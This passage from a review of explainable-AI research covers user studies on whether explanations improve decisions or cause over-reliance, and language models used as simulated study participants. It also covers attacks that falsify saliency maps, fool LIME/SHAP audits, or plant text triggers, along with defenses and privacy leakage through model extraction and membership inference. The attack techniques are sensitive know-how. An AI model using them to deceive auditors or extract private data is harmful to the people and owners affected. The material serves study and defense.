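| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between the types were not statistically significant (p = 0.49), but the interval for counterfactuals is wide enough for them to be clearly worse than attributions or somewhat better, so this result doesn't show that the types are equally good. Haag's counterfactual category also includes anchors, which describe changes that would leave the prediction the same.

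Five unusual results caused most of the variation between experiments. Without them, the share of the variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%, while the average gain barely changed, at 0.10. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same type can help in one experiment and hinder in another. This might explain the unusual results, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

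Developers often add explanations to increase trust, but the pooled evidence that this works is weaker than it looks. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a small positive correlation between explainability and trust, given as 0.196 in their table and 0.194 in their text. At either value, explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but on the scale they cite, moderate correlations start at 0.3. They say they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they count 30 studies that measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. It is unclear how those 30 produced correlations.

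### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation that shows how a model works should help people predict the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one of the first carefully controlled tests of this, with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000.

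In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They next saw the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input with the model's output and predicted its output on an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed by always predicting the true answer.

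The experiment covered five methods. LIME listed five influential features. Anchor gave a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Prototype showed a similar example that the model had learned to use for comparison. Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until it became a counterfactual, and Composite combined all four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by dataset and then by test:

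| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's on incomes and Prototype's in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, and most of the margins of error were around 9 or 10 points. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice. Prototype needs its own neural network, so its users were predicting a different model from the other groups. The results are too imprecise to rank the five methods, but they show that none of them made the models easy to predict.

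In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule didn't help them because it only described what happens when "bittersweet" is present. It showed that the word was enough for the prediction, but not whether the prediction needed it, which is also the difference between sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

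Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. The ratings didn't predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Composite explanations received some of the highest ratings, but accuracy on incomes rose by only 0.3 points with them. This fits the earlier warning that satisfaction scales measure plausibility more than fidelity.

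### Comparing explanation types on decisions

Most users want to make good decisions rather than predict a model's output. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) tested whether four types of explanation helped them do so. In one experiment, 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. Each participant judged 32 cases, first alone and then after seeing a model's prediction. Different groups saw how important each feature was to the model overall, how much each feature contributed to the prediction, similar cases, a counterfactual, or no explanation.

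Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and calibrate their trust in it. On the forest task, many explanations provided none of these benefits. On the reoffending task, feature contributions provided the most, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust calibration, even though they resemble the way people explain decisions to each other. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests, so prior knowledge may have made the explanations useful. But the two tasks also differ in other ways, and participants may have misjudged their own knowledge.

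*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who should have knowledge that volunteers lack. The analysts reviewed transactions with help from their company's real fraud model. The study compared LIME with two attribution methods for models built from decision trees, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP), and measured the analysts' speed, accuracy, false alarms and share of fraud caught. The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's fraud score lowered their accuracy, and adding explanations recovered only part of the loss.

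*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) followed up on this early result by testing the same three methods, again with three professional analysts, in a more realistic setup. It found no evidence that any of the methods added value. Three analysts are too few to show that explanations never help with fraud detection, but a company choosing between LIME and TreeSHAP should not rely on the 2021 comparison.

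Counterfactuals have done poorly in the pooled data and with Wang and Yin's participants, possibly because each shows only one way to change the output. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that gives a range for each feature. For the refused loan applicant, a point counterfactual would be a debt of 0.41 with income and savings unchanged. An interval counterfactual could be an income of 0.2 to 0.3, savings of 0.5 to 0.6 and a debt of 0.31 to 0.41. The bank would approve any combination within those ranges.

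In one study, 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices in three rounds. Each participant was assigned to receive SHAP values, point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation throughout. In the first round, they saw the AI's estimate with any explanation assigned to them. The interval group came significantly closer to the true prices than the group without explanations. The SHAP and point groups also came slightly closer, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.163 and 0.079, respectively).

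Röber and colleagues' experiment supports the conclusion that interval counterfactuals were better than no explanation, but not the claim in their abstract that intervals were clearly superior to the other explanation types. No difference between the explanation types was significant. The interval group passed the significance threshold against the control group and another group narrowly missed it, which is weak evidence that the interval group did better than the other.

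In the second round, participants saw only the house's details and had to predict both the AI's estimate and the true price. None of the explanations made a significant difference to either prediction. This later test on tabular data therefore does not support Hase and Bansal's best result, LIME's gain on the income data, although the method and the task were different.

In the third round, participants chose between the AI's estimate and their own for each house, and a higher score improved their chance of winning a gift card. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group, but only when all ten features of the house were visible. People tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates, so choosing the AI was generally wise. But the AI's accuracy was the same for everyone, so the experiment did not test whether interval counterfactuals would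 help people abandon a bad model.

### Why explanations can increase over-reliance

Explanations can raise people's scores by making them accept more of an AI's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had found improvements only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human–AI team. A participant would then do best by accepting all of its advice, like the loan officer in the earlier example. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong.

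*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found the same pattern for feature-based explanations but not for examples. Both types made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people who saw feature-based explanations followed it too often, which could cancel the gain. People who saw examples kept their accuracy, and only in that group did people and the AI do better together than either did alone. Haag's pooled gain for examples is close to zero, so this advantage evidently doesn't hold for every task.

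One proposed cause of over-reliance is that people take any explanation as a sign of competence. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), participants made decisions about nutrition with or without AI support. Those who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26). When participants compared two styles of explanation, 68% found one more helpful, but overall the two groups performed about equally well. In a study described in AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), volunteers matched academic papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from explanation methods thought the highlights were helpful and felt more confident, yet made significantly worse decisions.

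The mere presence of an explanation may have reassured people in these studies, but the highlights may instead have drawn their attention to the wrong words. Haag cites an investment experiment in which attributions changed how people weighed the available information, sometimes for the worse. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a group that sees meaningless explanations. If that group accepts just as much advice, people aren't being persuaded by the content of the explanations.

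Checking an explanation also takes more effort than accepting the advice. An officer has to read the explanation, compare it with the file and decide whether it makes sense, but can accept the advice with one click. Raees and Papangelis list complacency and a belief in the system's superiority among the reasons for over-reliance. They trace under-reliance to people's confidence in their own ability and a general dislike of advice from algorithms. An explanation that reduces over-reliance may increase under-reliance, and vice versa.

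Careful readers may also over-rely on the AI, because most explanations give them nothing to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely improve the joint performance of people and AI unless they let people verify the advice. For example, a loan officer might learn that debt contributed −0.30 to an applicant's score. That may describe the model accurately, but it isn't evidence of whether the applicant would repay. If the explanation instead pointed to a payslip that contradicts the stated income, the officer could check the payslip. Examples may sometimes work better than attributions because a past applicant's known outcome is evidence about the decision itself.

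*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) tested whether making people think before they see the answer helps, using an AI that gave nutrition advice. People who saw a recommendation and its explanation together made better choices at the time but did not learn anything they could use later. The same was true of people who had to choose before seeing the AI's advice. People who saw only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion both made better choices and learned. These experiments show that people thought harder, but they don't show that people became better at rejecting bad advice, because the AI was always right.

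Evidence on appropriate reliance is mixed. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 studies, explanations and other interventions improved it in seven, harmed it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

### Whether automatic scores predict human results

Automatic measures take less work than these experiments, but they can replace them only if the explanations that score best also help people most. That is doubtful for fidelity, because an attribution can describe a wrong prediction as accurately as a right one. Even perfect fidelity therefore need not help an officer tell the two apart. Fidelity should be more useful to someone who wants to know what the model will do.

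A recent experiment on house prices does link an explanation's fidelity to the model with users' accuracy. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) explained a model's valuation of a house by showing similar houses and adjusting their values for the differences. For example, if a similar house is worth $500,000 and the target house has 500 more square feet at $70 each, the adjusted value is $535,000. The simplest version made no adjustments, and others used straight-line trends. The most elaborate version followed the model's own curve in small steps, changing one feature at a time. It matched the model best, and users were most accurate with it.

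This link is encouraging, but it follows partly from the study's design. Each adjusted value is an estimate of the answer, so a version that matches the model more closely gives users a better number to copy. An attribution such as "debt: −0.30" doesn't give users an estimate to copy, so a higher fidelity score for attributions may not have a comparable effect.

In a Japanese study of imaginary loan refusals, participants were moderately more willing to make the changes a counterfactual explanation suggested when those changes were closer to their current situation. The distance between the original input and the changed one therefore gives some indication of whether an applicant will follow the advice, though a mathematically small change can still be impossible for a person to make.

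Results were less favorable on the fraud task, where the 2022 experiment with real analysts found no evidence that TreeInterpreter, TreeSHAP or LIME added value. In the computer simulation of that task in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), however, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP did better than LIME when the simulated user saw only the explanation and not the transaction. Another score measured how well the explanations matched the features that analysts considered important. For fraudulent transactions, TreeInterpreter scored 2.21, TreeSHAP 2.15 and LIME 2.05, with overlapping margins of error.

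The simulation's result for LIME may still be correct. LIME's explanations repeatedly named the same feature, which would make them less useful for telling fraud from legitimate transactions. But analysts also see the transaction and the fraud score, so even a more informative explanation may add nothing that an experienced analyst doesn't already know.

### Language models as simulated participants

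Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can replace volunteers. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They asked whether the models would rank the explanations in the same order as people did, though they did not expect the scores to match.

A model can get the order right even if its scores are wrong. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ be the amounts by which the AI model's scores differ from them. The order is certain to survive if

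$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 59% with another, while the AI model scores 90% and 87%. The model's scores are 26 and 28 points too high, but the first explanation still ranks higher because these errors differ by 2 points, less than the 5-point gap between people's scores. When explanations have similar effects, the errors must be closer together to guarantee the same ranking. In one of the human studies, which taught people to predict blood alcohol levels, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither.

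The average results across the 14 models were positive in every study:

| Human study | What the AI models had to reproduce | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Order of six conditions | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Order of three conditions | 0.71 |
| Reliance on income predictions | Order of three conditions | 0.67 |
| Improving a medical model | Order of three conditions | 0.57 |
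| Loan refusals | Preference for smaller changes | 0.51 |

The correlations for three conditions are weaker evidence than they seem, because three conditions have only six possible orders, and a random order has a correlation of 0.5 or more with the human one half the time. Four of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly on the reliance task, which comes from the 2023 study that favored examples, and eight did so on the teaching task. Random orders would have matched in two or three cases on each task. Kenny and colleagues also treated the human order as fixed, so their margins of error leave out the possibility that a new group of people would produce a different one.

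The loan figure is the correlation between the size of a change and the AI model's tendency to make it, so unlike the other figures, it doesn't measure how closely the model matches people. People's own preference was only moderate, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 may resemble them less than one with 0.50. Kenny and colleagues nevertheless average this figure with the others to get an overall score of 0.65.

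The film result is the most convincing because it covers six conditions, which makes it much less likely to be due to chance. However, it measures how likely people say they are to watch a film, which is a matter of persuasion. The harder question is whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes, and simulated participants can be too capable for that test. On a second reliance task, classifying short biographies, the AI models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their accuracy very little.

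Language models that stand in for users predicting another model's output may also ignore the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns. If the simulator is capable enough to work out the answer from the input alone, a high score doesn't show whether the explanation helped. Hase and Bansal dealt with the same problem in people by first measuring how well participants predicted without explanations, and Kenny and colleagues also recommend a control condition with no explanation.

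Kenny and colleagues suggest using simulated participants to shortlist explanation methods before piloting them with people. They found that 100 runs recovered about 93% of the comparisons a model produces with the full set of runs. More runs make a model's ranking more repeatable, but they cannot correct a ranking that differs from the human one.

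## Whether an attacker can falsify an explanation

The experiments on trust and reliance assumed that nobody had tampered with the explanations, but some people have a reason to. A bank may want to hide that its model uses race, and a fraudster may want a doctored application to look ordinary. Warnecke and colleagues call an explanation method robust if no deliberate change to the input can decouple the explanation from the prediction. The same idea applies to attackers who change the model or its data.

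*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys attacks that change a model's explanation, its prediction, or both. A bank hiding bias wants to change the explanations for its decisions but not the decisions themselves. A fraudster wants to change the decision without changing the explanation, so that an analyst notices nothing. Other attackers change both and use the new explanation to draw attention away from what they altered. A method can resist one of these attacks and fail against another. For example, if a method always gave the explanation "debt", no attacker could alter it, but a doctored application would get the same innocent-looking explanation as any other.

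### Who alters what, and who believes it

| Altered part | Likely attacker | Person misled | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Outsider who supplies the image or file | User | A scan gets the same diagnosis, but the heatmap points to different tissue |
| Training data | Data supplier | User or analyst | The model learns to produce a false heatmap when an image carries a hidden pattern |
| Reference data | Data supplier or model owner | Auditor | A skewed background sample makes SHAP underrate a sensitive feature |
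| Model | Owner or insider | Auditor | A retrained model makes the same decisions but highlights other features |
| Explanation | Model owner | Customer | Published rules match the decisions but leave out race in favor of a correlated feature |

The scan example comes from *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues that covers work up to March 2024. They warn that a radiologist might take a biopsy from the wrong place even though the diagnosis was right. They also found that most published attacks require knowledge of the model's parameters and of the explanation method, which makes developers and insiders the most likely attackers. However, some later attacks only query the model, so outsiders may be able to carry them out too.

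Whether an attack succeeds also depends on what the person can see. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) analyzes cases in which someone can compare the input with the model's output and explanation, and so may notice a mismatch. People often fail to notice, however. Baniecki and Biecek cite an experiment in which 140 crowd workers judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them.

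### What attacks have achieved against each type

Saliency maps have received the most attention. Many image networks use ReLU, so their output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and the gradient is constant on each piece. Sarpong and Commey explain that a tiny step across a crease barely changes the prediction but makes the gradient jump. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ has a crease where $x_1 = x_2$. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (0.50, 0.51) and (0, 1) at (0.51, 0.50), yet its output is 0.50 at both points. The loan formula has no creases, so editing an application does not change its gradient.

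Researchers have used this weakness to alter the explanation maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM by making changes to the image that people cannot see. Model owners can also retrain a network so that its maps change on every image while its accuracy stays about the same. Researchers usually check that the predicted class is unchanged, then measure success by the overlap or rank correlation between the old and new maps.

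A model owner can mislead an auditor who relies on the surrogate methods LIME or SHAP. Both explain a model from its outputs on artificial inputs, and the model can treat those inputs differently from real ones. Other attacks change SHAP's reference data without changing the model. Their success depends on how far the sensitive feature falls in the ranking and how closely the altered data resemble the original.

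Attacks on counterfactuals have received much less attention, though Baniecki and Biecek list one in which the owner manipulates a neural network to change its counterfactuals. A single query exposes a false counterfactual, so the greater danger is advice that is true but unhelpful. Defenders measure how often a counterfactual stops working after a small change to the input or the model.

### Worst-case and average scores

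An attacker looks for the most damaging change, so a natural measure searches for it too. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, use

$$R(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \left\lVert \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}-\frac{\phi(x+\delta)}{\lVert\phi(x+\delta)\rVert}\right\rVert-\gamma\,\lVert \ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta)\rVert$$

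Here $\phi$ is the attribution, $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\varepsilon$, and $\ell$ is the list of log-probabilities the model gives to the classes. The first term compares the directions of the two attributions and ranges from 0 when they are the same to 2 when they are opposite. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalizes changes that also move the output. For the two points on either side of the crease in $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the output doesn't move and the score is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

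A search of this kind returns the worst change it finds, but a better search might find a worse one, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that such scores mostly expose weaknesses of the model. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half the copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. To the network these were different images, so different explanations were no fault of the method. They propose averaging over inputs that the model itself treats as similar:

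$$\text{OSR}(x)=\text{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\rVert\big]$$

The average covers inputs $\tilde x$ that are close to $x$ and whose score for the predicted class is within a set distance of the score for $x$. A separate network generates these inputs. On handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, this measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained models. An older measure did not, ranking Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained photograph model and fourth on the badly trained one.

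The consistent order is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the measure depends on the size of the attributions. Dividing them all by ten would make a method look ten times as robust. The standard for similar output was also loose, since a generated image's class score could differ from the original's by up to 5 points. With the other scores fixed, a 5-point difference changes the odds of the class by a factor of about 150.

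An average can also hide the rare, large change that an attacker needs. If one in 20 nearby inputs reversed the map and the others left it unchanged, the average change in direction would be 0.1 and the worst would be 2. Kiourti and colleagues' measure suits a researcher comparing methods in general, but a hospital deploys one method with one model, and an attacker can exploit the weaknesses of either.

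Their results also suggest that greater robustness may reduce fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust but more faithful.

### Training smoother models

If creases and sharp bends make maps easy to falsify, a smoother model should help. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several ways of getting one, using ResNet-50 and a small collection of photographs in ten classes:

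| Approach | Accuracy | Sensitivity $R$ | Extra computation in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | None |
| Rounded version of ReLU from the start | 75% | 0.10 | None |
| Rounded version swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | None |
| Penalty on steep gradients | 84% | 0.11 | About four times the training time |
| Training on attacked images | 78% | 0.21 | Extra passes through the network |
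| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | None |

If we ignore the penalty term, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between the two maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. Swapping the function after training gave a perfect score only because it reduced the model to chance accuracy on the ten classes. A robustness score can therefore be meaningless unless accuracy is reported with it.

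The least demanding defense that worked was a larger learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. Large steps tend to carry training past narrow solutions and into flatter ones, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this also makes the model's output bend less as its input changes. The learning rates for the other defenses were also tuned, but the ordinary network's apparently was not, so some of those defenses' improvement may come from the learning rate too.

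The benefit was much smaller on a vision transformer, whose sensitivity started at 0.11 and fell to 0.07. It also often didn't extend to maps built from attention weights, the numbers that determine which parts of an input a transformer combines. A larger learning rate can concentrate these weights on fewer parts and make the maps easier to change. Replacing the usual attention mechanism restored the benefit, but developers then can't reuse existing pretrained models.

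Averaging the maps from several explanation methods is simpler, since it doesn't require retraining. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack that falsified one map but left the average close to the original. That attack targeted only one method, however, and an attacker who knows about the averaging can target the average instead.

### Guarantees for images

A certified bound replaces the search with a proof that no change below a given size can alter the result. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for individual pixels. They reduce each map to "important" for the top-ranked share of pixels and "unimportant" for the rest, then repeat this on 100 noisy copies of the image. If a pixel gets the same label often enough, they certify it. Otherwise they leave it blank. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a required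 frequency $\tau$, the label holds for every change smaller than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, as before. Their main setting, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, gives a radius of 0.10, with 99.9% confidence because the method relies on sampling.

That radius is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of one step on the usual 256-step scale to every value in a 224 × 224 color image has a size of about 1.5, or 15 times the radius. The guarantee doesn't cover this change, even though nobody would see it.

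Even so, it separated the 12 methods tested on five networks. RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the score changes, had the most certified pixels when maps were computed at the input level, followed by LRP. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had almost none. Methods such as Grad-CAM did better in the last layer, where maps are coarser.

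A certified map can still be uninformative. In the last layer of one network, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation produced nearly constant grid patterns, which had high certification rates. When Anani and colleagues combined four pictures into one image and asked for the evidence for one of them, those maps located that picture no better than chance.

The guarantee also covers only the map. A map that is guaranteed not to change helps an attacker who wants to change the prediction but keep the old explanation.

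### Guarantees for text

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) addresses that attack for a classifier that runs a base model on random subsets of a text's words and takes a majority vote of its predictions. A word's importance is the share of votes for the winning class among the subsets containing that word, divided by the number of words.

An attacker who replaces a word to change a classification struggles to hide the replacement. For example, a ten-word hotel review has 45 pairs of words. Suppose 30 pairs vote "genuine" and 15 vote "fake", and the attacker replaces one word to make "fake" win, which requires 23 votes. The new word appears in only nine pairs, and the other 36 supply at most 15 votes for "fake", so at least eight of the nine must vote "fake". With 23 "fake" votes in total, the average word appears in only 4.6 pairs that vote "fake", so the replacement is likely to stand out.

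Wang and Jia use this reasoning to guarantee that an explanation's most important words include at least a certain number of the words an attacker altered. This minimum rises when the explanation lists more words and falls when the attacker may alter more. In tests on film reviews with planted trigger words, their method's top five words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favors their method somewhat, because they computed the Shapley values on the base model instead of the voting classifier they were explaining. Computing them on the voting classifier would have taken too much computation.

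The explanation and its guarantee add less than half a second, but only because the classifier has already done the slow computation. An ordinary prediction in these tests used 1,000 subsets, and the guarantees used 10,000. A company with a conventional text classifier would have to replace it to get this protection.

### Protecting audits and advice

An auditor who uses LIME or SHAP can check whether the model treats artificial inputs differently from real records. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) compare the model's output for each artificial input with its outputs for similar real records, and discard the inputs with abnormal outputs. On data about defendants in Florida, they measured how well LIME's ranking of features matched the features the model used. The rank correlation was 0.31 without an attack, 0.10 under attack, and 0.31 once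 the check was added. For SHAP on German credit data, the figures were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.27.

Proving that the owner cheated was harder with LIME than with SHAP. With LIME, honest models scored as high as 0.11 on Carmichael and Scheirer's suspicion score and dishonest ones as low as 0.12, so an auditor choosing a cutoff in advance could easily accuse an honest company. With SHAP, the gap was much wider, from 0.00 to 0.12. The auditor also needs a separate set of real records, though a small one was enough in their tests.

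Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value and found that the product withstood somewhat stronger attacks than either method alone. They acknowledge that they didn't test it against an attack designed for the combination. The product is also positive when both values are negative. If LIME gives the refused loan applicant's debt −0.60 and SHAP gives it −0.30, the product is +0.18, as if the debt had counted in the applicant's favor.

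Most defenses for counterfactuals aim to keep the advice valid when something changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes guarantees that hold with a stated probability after retraining, for any change in the model's parameters within set limits, or for small changes to the counterfactual itself. In the loan model, cutting debt from 0.60 to 0.41 is enough today. If the bank might later shift every coefficient by up to 0.1, the worst-case coefficients are 0.7 for income, 0.4 for savings and −1.1 for debt. To guarantee approval in that case, the applicant has to cut debt to just under 0.31, a reduction about 50% larger.

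It is hard to say which of these methods gives the most protection for the least effort. *RobustX* (2025), which presents a software library for testing them, describes the research as fragmented, with implementations that are often incompatible. The guarantees also assume limited changes to the model, so they don't hold if a bank replaces its model altogether.

### Why results on images don't settle the matter for code

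Much of this evidence depends on changes too small to see, which have no equivalent in program code. A malware detector may record whether an app requests a certain permission as 0 or 1, so the smallest possible change is 1, ten times the radius that Anani and colleagues certified for images. For such an app, the same radius would guarantee only that an unchanged input keeps its explanation.

Attacks don't transfer directly either. A gradient step might change a permission from 0 to 0.03, which no real app can have, and a larger edit may stop the program from working. But malware authors write the whole program, and nobody has a clean original to compare it with, so their changes don't need to be small.

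Warnecke and colleagues tested explanation methods on app features, PDF files, bytecode and source code, but they relied on existing studies for robustness to attack, and the two they named used images. Their own tests revealed a different weakness in SHAP, which gave every feature of one harmless Android app a score of zero because its random changes never altered the predicted class. An attacker who could cause that result would deprive the user of an explanation without needing to falsify one.

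The lack of published attacks on a method is a poor reason to trust it, because the research has gaps. Baniecki and Biecek found that eight of 11 studies attacking image explanations used the same photograph collection, ImageNet, and that there was still no clear defense against backdoors and poisoned data in 2023. Pachl and colleagues found few studies of counterfactuals, text, graphs or time series. Even the methods that did best on certified images have known or likely weaknesses. Researchers have falsified LRP maps with invisible changes, and RISE relies on partly covered images, which a model built to deceive could in principle detect as artificial.

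## What explanations reveal about the model and the data

An accurate explanation can still do harm, because it reveals information about the model and the person concerned. For the bank's loan formula, the gradient is the list of weights, (0.8, 0.5, −1.0). A competitor could apply for a loan, read the weights from the explanation and use them to work out other applicants' data from their explanations. Suppose the competitor obtains the refused applicant's letter, which lists the zero-baseline attributions. Savings have an attribution of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5, so the applicant's savings are 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The same division gives the applicant's income and debt.

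The competitor copied the bank's formula, which is model extraction and harms the model's owner. It also recovered the applicant's figures. This is model inversion, the reconstruction of a private input. If an attacker recovers only one hidden feature, such as race, researchers call it attribute inference. A third harm, membership inference, is finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, if a bank trained a model only on customers in arrears, anyone who could confirm that a neighbor's record was in the data would learn that the neighbor had missed payments.

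### What the explanation adds

Some of this is possible without explanations. If the bank publishes its scores, an attacker can submit three files, each with a 1 for one feature and zeros for the others, and the three scores are the weights. A gradient reveals all three weights at once, so it saves the attacker two queries. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of 25 attack studies, call this kind of difference marginal leakage:

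$$\Delta = M(o, e, K, Q) - M(o, K, Q)$$

Here $M$ is the attack's success, $o$ is the prediction the attacker sees, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is the attacker's background knowledge and $Q$ is the number of queries allowed. Only the explanation may differ between the two terms.

Few studies isolate this difference, because a new attack usually changes several things at once. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used explanations to decide which parts of an image to disturb, then measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. It identified training images much better than older attacks. But a version that chose the parts without explanations also beat the older attacks by a wide margin, so much of the improvement came from the new procedure.

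A cleaner experiment compared copies of image classifiers trained on predictions alone with copies trained on predictions plus explanations. Adding explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two simple datasets, and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones.

An explanation that is revealing on its own can also have marginal leakage close to zero. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested a membership attack that combined the explanation, the prediction and the model's loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The combination did no better than the best single source. The explanation may therefore add nothing for an attacker who knows the true answer and can compute the loss, but an attacker who sees only a label and an explanation may depend on it.

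### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Security papers often describe an attacker as having only "black-box" access. Oksuz and colleagues object that this covers very different situations, since a service can hide its parameters and still return a gradient with every prediction. They sort attacks by how the attacker gets the explanation:

| Route | What it would look like at the bank |
|---|---|
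| The service returns it | An attacker applies for loans and reads the explanations |
| The attacker derives it | The bank gives only scores, and the attacker runs LIME on them |
| Someone else's report leaks | A thief steals an applicant's refusal letter |
| Privileged access | An employee uses the tools that developers use to debug the model |
| A published global explanation | The bank releases a decision tree that imitates its model |

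If a bank stops sending explanations, it blocks the first route but not the second. Limiting the number of queries doesn't protect against a stolen letter. Once the bank publishes a surrogate tree, it can't take it back, and one study in the review found that such a surrogate can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does.

### Copying the model

Gradients let an attacker copy a model with few queries, even when the model isn't linear. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows how to recover a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The gradient of such a network changes only where a hidden neuron switches on or off, so the attacker searches along a line for two nearby points with different gradients. The difference between the gradients is that neuron's weights, scaled by its effect on the output and known only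 up to sign. For example, the gradients of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ on the two sides of the line $x_1 = x_2$ differ by (1, −1), which gives the weights of a neuron that compares the two inputs. The attack needs on the order of $h \log h$ queries for $h$ hidden neurons, however many features the input has, provided that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

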